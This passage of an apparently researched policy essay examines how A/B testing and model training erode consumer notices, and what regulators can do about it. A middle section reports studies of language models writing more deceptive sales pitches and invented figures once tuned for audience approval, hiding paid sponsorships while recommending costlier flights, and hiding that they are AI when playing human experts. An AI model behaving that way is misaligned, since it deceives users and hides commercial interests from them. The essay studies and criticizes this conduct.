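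Meta then extended the method to other countries by adding it to a "general global playbook" for use in the United States, Europe, India, Brazil and elsewhere. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". The company also changed the library so that searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out scams that Meta has already blocked. Meta also reruns its enforcement checks on every ad that appears in a new search. Managers considered removing keyword search entirely but decided against it because they worried about how regulators would react.

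Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads is not misleading and that suggesting otherwise is "disingenuous". He argued that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. He said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year and denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

Part of this is right. Deleting a fraudulent ad protects people whatever the motive, and rechecking every ad that turns up in a search is a sensible way to catch some that the first filter missed. User reports are also better evidence than the library because they don't depend on a regulator's choice of keywords. But Stone's inference from the library to the platform holds only if staff remove scams just as diligently outside the regulator's searches, and it fails when they choose their own searches to match the regulator's.

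Meta's own tests found that verifying advertisers, a more direct measure, immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in markets such as Taiwan, where the law required it. This was a much smaller drop than the fall to zero in search results, but it changed the ads people saw. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often.

Of the large-platform cases, this one has the best evidence of purpose, because employees wrote down the measure, the method and the intended audience. But the account rests on documents Reuters selected, and no court has tested it. It also doesn't establish that Japan left advertisers unverified because of the clean-up.

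### The feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, and the option to switch must be easy to reach from the feed. Platforms have a strong reason to prefer that few people switch. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and those users spent substantially less time on both services.

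Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram offered a feed not based on profiling. The option was hard to find, and people who chose it were returned to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in preliminary proceedings that a choice that doesn't last is a prohibited dark pattern. It ordered Meta to make the option direct and simple for Dutch users and keep their choice in place, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

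Resetting the feed each time the app opens effectively weakens the choice while still offering it. Suppose switching takes two taps and someone opens the app ten times a day. Keeping the unprofiled feed then takes 20 taps a day, while keeping the profiled one takes none. Most people would give up within a week, and a company that counted the users who stayed on the unprofiled feed could conclude that hardly anyone wanted it.

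The 2020 experiment shows that Meta knew how much a chronological feed reduces time spent. It did not test where to put the switch or whether to remember the user's choice, and nobody has traced those design decisions to a test. The reset could have begun as a default that engineers never revisited. The court did not need to decide whether the design was intentional, because the act also covers unintentional dark patterns. Meta said that it would appeal and that the European Commission, not national courts, should enforce the act.

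## Do language models tuned for approval or sales drop their notices?

A social network's engineers can program the word "Sponsored" to appear above an ad whatever the ad says. In a chatbot, a language model writes most of what the user sees, so it usually has to write any notice itself, such as a statement that a recommendation is paid for, that the speaker is software, or that the advice doesn't come from a doctor. The notice may appear in one conversation and not in the next, even if nobody has changed the design.

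Training affects how often a language model's answers include notices. Companies first train the model to predict text and then adjust it toward answers that score well. The scores may come from people who rate answers, from software that predicts those ratings, or from users' clicks and purchases. A score usually applies to the whole answer, so a disclaimer that makes answers slightly less appealing can become rarer even if nobody at the company thinks about disclaimers.

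Suppose a model writes product recommendations, and half of its drafts state that the seller paid for the recommendation. The model writes two drafts for each product, a reader picks one, and the company trains the model to write more like the winners. When only one of the two drafts contains the notice, readers pick that draft 45% of the time. If *p* is the share of drafts with the notice, the share among the winners is

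p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.45

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts have the notice, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. One round of training lowers the share of drafts with the notice from 50% to 47.5%, a drop the company would hardly detect. If each new model includes the notice as often as the previous round's winning drafts did, fewer than 10% of drafts contain it after 22 rounds. The share would rise if readers picked the draft with the notice more than half the time.

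### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models in much this way, but for only one round. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts in the article.

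For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 audience members with short biographies, generating each member's thoughts on the two versions and choice between them. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

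The researchers then had GPT-4o check texts about 1,024 new items per task for misconduct. For sales pitches, it judged whether the text would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. For "disinformation", it looked for any figure not in the source material.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

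The sales and election pairs mix results from different experiments. For example, the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama after text feedback. The sales gains measure how often simulated customers chose the trained model's product when they had to buy one of two, so "6.3%" means that the model's pitch won 56.3% of these contests instead of half. The table pairs each gain with the same model's misconduct, always after text feedback.

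| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
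| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's social media posts fit the title best, since invented figures nearly tripled as the posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but contained fewer invented figures. The sales result is fragile because Llama's 14.0% increase amounts to about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole increase comes from one check. In the other two, the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

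A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence about sales. In it, El and Zou described the customers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After text feedback, Llama's pitches won 57.1% of contests, and the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, with an increase in all three checks. With this audience, however, invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average.

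In a survey covering 49 products, real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. Each participant made about 25 of these choices, so they are less informative than single choices from 925 different people would be. The survey measured which pitch was more appealing and did not test whether it misled anyone.

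*Moloch's Bargain* studies deception, and none of its tasks required the model to keep a notice. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not name a material. Making up a detail like this is different from leaving out a required notice. To test for such omissions, researchers could add a required sentence, such as one stating the renewal price, to every product description and compare how many sales pitches include it before and after training.

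Companies already train models on real clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model at Meta, which suggests wording to advertisers, who choose what to run. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the model raised the share of people who clicked by 6.7% compared with a model trained to imitate good ads. The test measured clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not whether the new wording omitted prices or conditions more often.

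### Web pages that imitate other web pages

A model can also produce a weak notice without any reward for sales. The models tested in *Deception at Scale* often put deceptive designs into online shops without being asked to.

Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, suggest two reasons why language models produce manipulative designs. Models learn to write web pages from existing ones, where such designs are common, and can reproduce them as ordinary conventions. Many models also process only a page's code, not its rendered appearance, so they can miss a fee in tiny, faint type. Even when Mehta and colleagues had a model generate pages that were supposed to be clean, some contained design violations.

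Even if imitation is the cause, optimization may have contributed earlier, because a model can spread designs that won someone else's A/B tests, as a company does when it copies its rivals.

Reinforcement learning can also discourage these designs. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model to recognize 19 design problems, including hidden costs, and raised its accuracy score from 36% to 84%. Developers could use its output as a reward when they train another model to write pages. The researchers deliberately inserted the problems in the test pages, so the detector may do worse on ones that arise naturally.

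### Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted medical disclaimers in answers from models released between 2022 and early 2025. They sent the models 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images, and repeated each request three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

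The share of answers to the written questions that had a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models from that year would be about 10%.

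Successive versions of the same model are better evidence, because the company and the task stay the same. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a disclaimer for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7%, and the November version for none. A change OpenAI made during those six months probably removed the disclaimers.

Other researchers have since found that chatbot answers are often cautious, but they counted referrals to doctors as well as disclaimers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. They found that 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. They classified each answer by its strongest warning, so an answer that urged someone to see a doctor went into the same category whether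 or not it also had a disclaimer. Chatbots may have stopped describing their own limits while continuing to send people to doctors.

Disclaimer rates also vary with the type of question and the prompt, so a change of a few percentage points between two studies means little. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested chatbots on low back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, far above its rate for mammograms. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025), the share of Gemini 1.5's answers with a caution ranged from 20.0% to 77.3% depending on the prompt.

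Training on ratings could explain the decline in explicit disclaimers if raters preferred answers without them. Sharma and colleagues raise the related possibility that models favor fluent conversation and engagement. They could not identify the cause because companies don't publish how they train models to handle disclaimers.

Better accuracy could also explain the drop in disclaimers. Among the models that interpreted images, those with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. But newer models tend to be more accurate and also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy was the reason.

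A company may also have removed the disclaimers deliberately because users found them repetitive. Part of the notice may have moved from the answer to the page around it, since ChatGPT's website always shows a reminder that the chatbot can make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues would not have captured that reminder because they accessed the models through programming interfaces, which return only the model's text. Gemini's high rates on images show that a newer model can still include disclaimers if its developer wants it to.

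No law required these statements from general chatbots, so their disappearance can't show whether a mandated notice would disappear too. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to add a disclaimer to clinical messages that generative AI writes for patients, unless a licensed professional reviews them first.

### Sponsored flights

An undisclosed payment is closer to existing law, because the FTC treats hidden advertising as deceptive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, encouraged but did not strictly require the assistant to favor airlines that paid the site a commission. Sponsored flights cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives, and 18 of the 23 models recommended them more than half the time.

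In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and hid the price in 21%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about cost, flight time or stops.

Models that concealed sponsorship did not always push the sponsored flights hard. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight only 28% of the time in the first experiment and almost never described it more favorably in the second. Yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed sponsored flights much harder but concealed the sponsorship in fewer than 40% of cases. Some models may leave out the sponsorship only because their instructions don't tell them to mention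 it.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with 12 models, mostly different ones. Concealment averaged 72% for ten open models and 69% for two from OpenAI. Their first attempt had produced a mistaken concealment rate of 3%, because the model that judged the answers could also read the assistant's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure.

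Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 1.0% of the time, down from 46.9%. The models could compare the flights fairly, but their behavior depended heavily on whose request they followed.

In both studies, an operator's instructions favored sponsors, but nobody trained the models on commissions. The models therefore commonly omitted the sponsorship even without optimization for sales. If a company rewarded its assistant for commissions, and customers booked fewer flights after hearing about the sponsorship, training would favor answers that left it out.

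### Where chatbots put their ads

So far, ads in the largest chatbots have mostly appeared outside the text the model writes. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced ad tests on January 16, 2026. According to CIPPIC, the tests started in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and later spread to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes a "sponsored" box much like those on social media.

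*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows ads below its answers and that Microsoft separates ads from the answers its Copilot assistant writes. It also reports that Google can place ads above, below or, in some countries, within its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also carries ads, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

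If the company's software adds the label, rather than the model, training the model on clicks cannot remove it. The company could still test smaller or paler labels, as Google did with search ads, but someone would have to design them.

Readers' preferences also give companies some reason to keep labeled ads separate. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 chatbot conversations and placed the same ad at four points in each answer. People compared the versions in pairs. They most often preferred labeled ads at the end, where they were also most likely to say they would click. They preferred unlabeled ads late in the answer, inside the text. An assistant trained on readers' ratings could therefore learn to blend unlabeled ads into its answers. Ai and colleagues did not compare labeled ads with unlabeled ones, so they could not measure how a label affects clicks.

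Payment could also influence an answer that contains no separate ad. A company might instruct or train its model to mention one brand more often, or to describe a rival less favorably. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that sponsorship rules assume there is a visible advertisement to label. Here no single sentence is the ad, because the payment changes how likely the model is to produce certain words.

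Labeling is even less consistent for ads that reach people through AI agents. An agent can search or shop for someone by calling outside services, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some of those services return ads along with their results. The model receives an ad's label as ordinary text and may leave it out of its answer.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, checked 101,363 such services in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 579. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had no disclosure at all, whether a label, the advertiser's name or the reason for the ad. They measured only what each service sent, so the labeled ads may have lost their labels before a person saw the answer.

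Optimization is a poor explanation for these missing labels. Many services changed their ads when a question suggested the user wanted to buy something, but their disclosures stayed the same. Pouryousef and colleagues found that most of the ads they could trace came from the services' own operators, usually as links that earn a commission. The operators may have not thought about labels or left them out on purpose. They have a reason to omit labels, since in other experiments a "Sponsored" label made AI agents less likely to choose the labeled item.

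### Laws that require AI to identify itself

Several laws now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required this since August 2, 2026, unless the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the person's first interaction with the system. The article also requires developers to mark AI-made content in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) to disclose that it is artificial.

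New York's rule for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Another California law, in force since 2019, prohibits companies from using an undisclosed bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something.

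A company can meet the three-hour rule with a timer and a fixed message, and training the model would not affect either. Fixed messages help less when a user asks the chatbot whether it is human, or where it studied medicine, because the model writes the reply. A sales chatbot may also sell more if it avoids saying whether it is human, since purchases fell sharply in 2019 when a chatbot identified itself at the start of a call.

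For *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep instructed 16 open models to act as professionals and then asked them how they had acquired their expertise. In reply to the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI about a third of the time, while those playing a neurosurgeon did so less than 4% of the time. Models disclosed it much more often when the instructions explicitly allowed them to. None of them had been trained to sell anything in those roles, so the instruction to play a human expert was enough to suppress the disclosure.

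## Which rules and safeguards keep a notice intact under optimization?

A chatbot reminder shown on a timer survives training because the model doesn't control it. Lawmakers can similarly protect a notice on a web page by fixing its words, size, position or duration so that no variant can change them.

### Fixed words, sizes and durations

California's social media warning law, Assembly Bill 56 of 2025, specifies the text of its notice, its minimum size, and when and how long it must appear. The law is set to apply from January 1, 2027, to all users except those a platform has reasonably determined to be over 17. On a user's first visit each day, a warning about mental health harms must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless the user closes it. After three hours of use, and every hour after that, the warning must fill at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds,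 and the user can't skip it.

A platform optimizing for time spent could not shrink, shorten or reword this warning. It could still choose what to show on the rest of the screen during the first ten seconds, and a video would compete well for attention. It could also make the closing icon as large and inviting as possible, since the law requires that icon to be conspicuous.

Cookie banners are the best evidence of how companies respond to such rules. Many companies added the reject button that regulators required but made the accept button stand out more.

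Amazon's settlement order, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, specifies fewer details. The Prime sign-up page must have a clear option to decline, so a link such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping" is not allowed. The enrollment button must mention Prime, and Amazon had to remove a pair of stacked sign-up buttons. The page must use the word "renews" or a similar one and always show the price and the automatic renewal.

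The order requires disclosures to be "easily noticeable and easily understandable by reasonable consumers", but it sets no type size, contrast or position for the price. Amazon can therefore test many designs, and a court must decide which ones fail the standard. The order covers only Prime in the United States and expires after ten years. If the FTC adopts a new subscription rule, that rule replaces the order's design requirements, even if it is weaker.

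A rule that sets only the position of a notice is not enough. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), the FTC alleged in January 2026 that the question-and-answer service JustAnswer advertised access for one to five dollars and then charged up to $125 a month. The fee appeared between the card fields and the confirmation button, where a buyer might be expected to look, but in smaller type than the text around it.

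A relative rule makes this harder. The Fees Rule requires the total price to be more prominent than other pricing information, so a ticket seller that wants to show the total in smaller type has to shrink the lower, pre-fee price too. A rule that the reject button must match the accept button works the same way. A company can still weaken a notice in ways the comparison doesn't cover, for example by placing a countdown timer next to it.

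In the United States, free speech law also limits what notices lawmakers can require. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked a health warning that had to cover 20% of the area of each advertisement for sugary drinks. The judges pointed to evidence that a warning half that size might work as well. A legislature that wants a large notice may therefore have to test smaller ones first.

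### Proof that customers understood

Willis proposes in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* that regulators judge what customers know instead of what the page looks like. A company would have to show that a sufficient share of its customers understood the key terms of their purchase. Independent testers would question a sample of real customers. The company could choose how to reach the required share, for example with a larger notice, a video or a simpler product.

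Under such a rule, a company would use its experiments to inform people. If the photo-storage service had to ensure that 70% of new customers knew the renewal price, its designers would look for the page that met this standard and lost the fewest sign-ups. Regulators would not have to predict every way of hiding a price, because if a page hid the price, fewer customers would know it when asked.

Government researchers have measured comprehension well enough to compare notices. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), the FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo gave 819 recent borrowers either the mortgage forms then in use or a prototype. Borrowers answered 61% of questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. The existing forms included federally required disclosures, so lenders could comply with the law and still leave many borrowers confused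 about their loans.

Britain has adopted a mild version of the idea. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to support their customers' understanding and, where appropriate, to test their communications, but it sets no pass mark. No regulator is known to have tried Willis's full proposal, with a required score and penalties for missing it, so there is no direct evidence of how companies would respond.

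One likely response is to choose customers who do well on the test. Suppose a lender needs a score of 80%, and that 90% of its customers with degrees understand the loan, compared with 60% of the others. The lender can pass without changing its notice if two-thirds of its customers have degrees. It might then advertise less to people without degrees, including some who would have benefited from the loan. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a minimum score for each group, though this would require larger surveys.

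### A comprehension floor inside the optimizer

A company could build a similar standard into its own software. Suppose the subscription service that used Thompson sampling also measures comprehension. With its clear page, 10% of visitors sign up and 70% understand the price. With its buried notice, 12% sign up but only 20% understand the price. The company sets the bandit to maximize sign-ups while keeping average comprehension at or above 50%.

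If *x* is the share of visitors who see the buried notice, the floor requires

70(1 − x) + 20x ≥ 50

This holds as long as *x* is at most 0.4. The bandit will therefore show the buried notice to 40% of visitors, and the sign-up rate will be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 12% = 10.8%. Every three displays of the clear page allow two of the buried one. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) proves more generally that when a limit applies to a whole run, a mixture of options can beat any single option.

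The result is worse if the bandit can tell visitors apart. In the earlier contextual bandit example, burying the price raised sign-ups from 6% to 12% among the half of visitors on a tight budget and lowered them from 14% to 12% among the rest. If comprehension rates are the same in both groups, the bandit shows the clear page to everyone who can easily afford the service and the buried notice to 80% of those who can't.

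| Rule given to the bandit | Visitors who see the buried notice | Sign-ups | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Nearly all | About 12% | About 20% |
| Average of at least 50% | 40% | 10.8% | 50% |
| Average of at least 50%, with personalization | 40%, all on a budget | 12.4% | 50% |
| At least 50% on every page shown | None | 10% | 70% |

With personalization, the company meets its floor and gets more sign-ups than it would by burying the price for everyone, but only 30% of the people on a budget understand the price.

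A floor on every page shown rules out the buried notice, because its 20% is below the 50% minimum. Compared with a floor on the average, this rule lowers the sign-up rate by 0.8 percentage points, or 800 fewer trials for every 100,000 visitors, but 20,000 more of those visitors understand the price.

This floor has weaknesses too. If a designer or a language model proposes a third page with 51% comprehension and 11% sign-ups, the bandit will switch to it, and comprehension will fall from 70% to 51%. The company therefore has to set the floor at the level of comprehension it wants, because optimization will tend to bring comprehension down to that level. A page can also meet the floor overall but miss it for one group of visitors, so personalized pages need a floor for each group as well.

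There is no public record of a company running a bandit algorithm with a minimum requirement for user comprehension. Bing's guardrails changed what Microsoft launched, which suggests companies can make such limits work when they want to. But executives who set a guardrail can also remove it when they miss a sales target, as Amazon's executives withdrew the clearer Prime page in December 2020.

### Gaming a comprehension quiz

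A comprehension floor depends on a quiz, and companies can make quizzes easy to pass. On the buried page, 20% of visitors know the price. If the quiz offers four possible prices and the other 80% guess, a quarter of them will be right by luck, for a total score of 40%. If the quiz asks a yes-or-no question, half of the guessers will be right, and the score will be 60%. The buried notice then passes a floor of 50%, although still only 20% of visitors know the price. Subtracting the expected lucky guesses would correct this, as long as people guess at random.

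Repeated testing also lets bad pages through. Suppose a company surveys 100 visitors about each page and accepts any page on which at least 50 answer correctly. A page that only 45% of visitors understand will pass about 18% of the time. If the company tries ten such pages, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. Requiring 59 correct answers would cut each page's chance to about 0.3%, and the chance that any of the ten passes to about 3%. The stricter threshold would also reject some good pages, unless the company surveyed more people.

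Companies could also game the content of the quiz. If the quiz asks only for the monthly price, the page that produces the highest scores will show the price in large type and may hide the renewal date or the way to cancel. An optimizer rewarded for quiz scores would find such a page even if no one intended it. The company could also ask the questions while the price is still on the screen, or survey only its most attentive customers.

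An outside tester could prevent much of this by keeping the questions secret, changing them often and choosing whom to ask. The best time to ask about a free trial is probably a few days before the first charge, when customers can still cancel and have to rely on what they remember. But the questions would remind customers of the charge, so those surveyed would no longer behave like the rest.

### Settings outside the company's interface

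An opt-out signal is an automatic message from a browser or device that refuses the sale or sharing of a person's data on every site they visit, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining opt-out signal*. The best-known version is Global Privacy Control. The user turns it on once, outside any website, so no site can weaken the choice through the design of its own button.

The earlier Do Not Track signal shows that the technology fails without legal force. Browsers offered it from around 2011, but most websites ignored it because no law required them to comply, and the group writing its standard disbanded in 2019. California made opt-out signals binding. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims, including that it had failed to honor Global Privacy Control.

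The California Opt Me Out Act requires browser makers to include a built-in way to send an opt-out signal, according to PYMNTS's *California’s Browser Opt-Out Law Puts Website Tracking Controls to the Test* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2027. The Markup, in *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), expects it to help people in other states too, since a browser maker may not want to produce a separate version for California.

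The rules for websites are also changing. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) addresses several ways sites could get around the signal. A site must apply the signal to the browser and any profile linked to that browser, even one without a name. It may offer a form asking for more details, such as an identity that would extend the refusal to offline sales, but it must honor the signal even if people ignore the form. CalPrivacy (2026), as the agency now calls itself, opened the formal comment period on December 4.

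The rules still leave room for optimization in one case. If a person once allowed a site to sell their data and later sends the signal, the site must honor the signal but may notify the person of the conflict. A company could A/B test that message and keep the version that persuades the most people to change their minds. It would also have a reason to get permission from as many visitors as possible beforehand, since that permission creates the conflict that lets it show the message.

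Sites can also ignore the signal, and Clym's *New browser privacy settings are coming in 2027. Will websites listen?* (2026) reports that many do. Clym sells software for complying with privacy laws, so it benefits from that conclusion, but regulators can check the claim by visiting sites with the signal turned on and recording what data the sites send.

Google makes Chrome and earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it has a financial reason to prefer that few people find the switch. Regulators would therefore have to watch how a handful of browsers design this one setting, but that is much easier than watching millions of banners. In the EU, the proposal for a similar signal depends on whether the Parliament can restore what the Council deleted in June.

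A signal can communicate a refusal but not the price of a subscription. For prices, the closest equivalent is a message that arrives outside the sign-up page. Rijo describes rules that Visa introduced in April 2020 for free trials. The merchant must send a receipt even when the first payment is zero, and must send a link for canceling at least seven days before the first charge. That charge must also be labeled on the bank statement as the end of a trial. These messages come too late to inform the original decision. The merchant also writes the emails, so it could test subject lines to find ones that few people open, though the bank statement entry is harder to hide.

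### Experiment records for auditors

Auditors can look for erosion directly if they can see which variants a company tested and what it launched. The order against Amazon provides some of this access. For five years, Amazon must save a copy of every page or screen used to join or cancel Prime in the United States, on every device, including anything behind links and pop-up hints. It must also keep complaints and refund requests. The FTC can demand documents with 14 days' notice and pose as a customer.

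With these screens, an investigator could reconstruct how the Prime page changed over time, which the public part of the FTC's complaint did not show. But the order doesn't mention test results. It requires Amazon to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance, and Amazon could argue that a losing variant is not one of them. The saved screens alone would not show whether Amazon had rejected a clearer page because it got fewer sign-ups.

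The EU's Digital Services Act regulates testing more closely. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and regulators can require them to explain how they design and test their algorithms. In the United States, a failed 2019 bill by Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer would have required large online services to disclose their behavioral experiments at least every 90 days and submit them to a review board.

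Even a short log would let an auditor check for drift. Suppose a company made 12 changes to its sign-up page over two years. The auditor could show people the versions before and after each change, without saying which came first, and ask which one makes the price easier to see. If the changes had no overall direction, about six would have made the price less visible, and ten or more would have done so only about one time in fifty. A count that high would be evidence of erosion, but a general move toward plainer pages could produce the same pattern, so the auditor would also need the test results.

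Companies could get around an audit by running tests in a country that doesn't require records, or by leaving the tests to a supplier. With a personalized system, a company could hand over thousands of screen variants without saying how many people saw each one. A useful log would have to include each variant's share of the traffic, the groups that saw it, every metric the company computed and the reason for the launch.

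Legally requiring companies to create such records would also remove the legal advantage they now gain by not testing. If every large company had to keep a log, an empty one would be a violation. Companies would object that the logs contain trade secrets, and a regulator could reasonably agree to keep the logs confidential.

### The case against strict rules

Gus Hurwitz, an American law professor, accepts that some dark patterns are a real problem but urges lawmakers to be cautious. In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (2020), he argues that good design is difficult and that every design influences its users, so a broad definition of manipulation can cover useful features as well as harmful ones. He thinks the FTC can already address the worst cases using its power over deceptive and unfair practices.

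Before a customer sends money to a new account, a banking app may show an alarming message and impose a delay, because the payment could be a scam. This design deliberately makes sending the money harder than canceling. A law against interfaces that "distort" behavior might cover it, and a cautious lawyer could tell the bank to remove it. Most definitions avoid this problem by covering only designs that impair an informed choice, but a company can't always predict how a court will apply that test.

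The existing powers Hurwitz relies on are slow to use. The Prime case, for example, took the FTC four and a half years. His argument is more persuasive against vague bans than against narrow rules, such as a required reject button, that specify exactly what companies must do.

Narrow rules have drawbacks too, because lawmakers rarely revise them. Congress wrote four text warnings for cigarette packs in 1984, and tobacco companies were still printing them forty years later. A fixed notice can also be wrong from the start. If a law required the exact label "AI-generated", which misled readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, publishers could not replace it with more precise wording.

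Testing can also improve notices. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (2015) describes a British trial in which researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority worked with insurers to send different renewal letters to more than 300,000 customers. Some letters printed last year's premium next to the new one. In home insurance, this led 11% to 18% more customers to switch or negotiate a lower price. Plainer letters and information leaflets had little effect. In 2017, the authority began requiring insurers to show the previous premium.

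This trial improved the notice because a regulator chose the metric. An insurer running the same test for its own purposes would have rejected the winning letter, since it lost the insurer customers. A ban on experimenting with mandated notices would have prevented the trial, and a committee might have chosen the plainer letter or the leaflet instead.

Regulators could set a default notice and let a company replace it with any version that an independent test shows customers understand at least as well. This would be a compromise between freezing notices and leaving them to companies. Companies could keep improving their pages, but a higher sign-up rate alone would not justify changing the notice. Small companies could use the default and avoid the cost of testing.

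### The law in December 2026

American subscription law depends heavily on the general standards in the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The FTC's "click to cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024, would have been more specific. It would have required sellers to put the key terms immediately next to the button or box where customers agree, get consent to the renewal separately from the rest of the purchase, and make canceling at least as easy as signing up.

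Part of the FTC's Negative Option Rule took effect in January 2025, and companies had until July 14 to comply with the rest. On July 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit vacated the entire rule. Federal law requires the FTC to publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. According to Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025), the agency had initially decided that its rule fell below that threshold and skipped the analysis. The court's decision rested on procedure, so it did not rule out similar requirements later.

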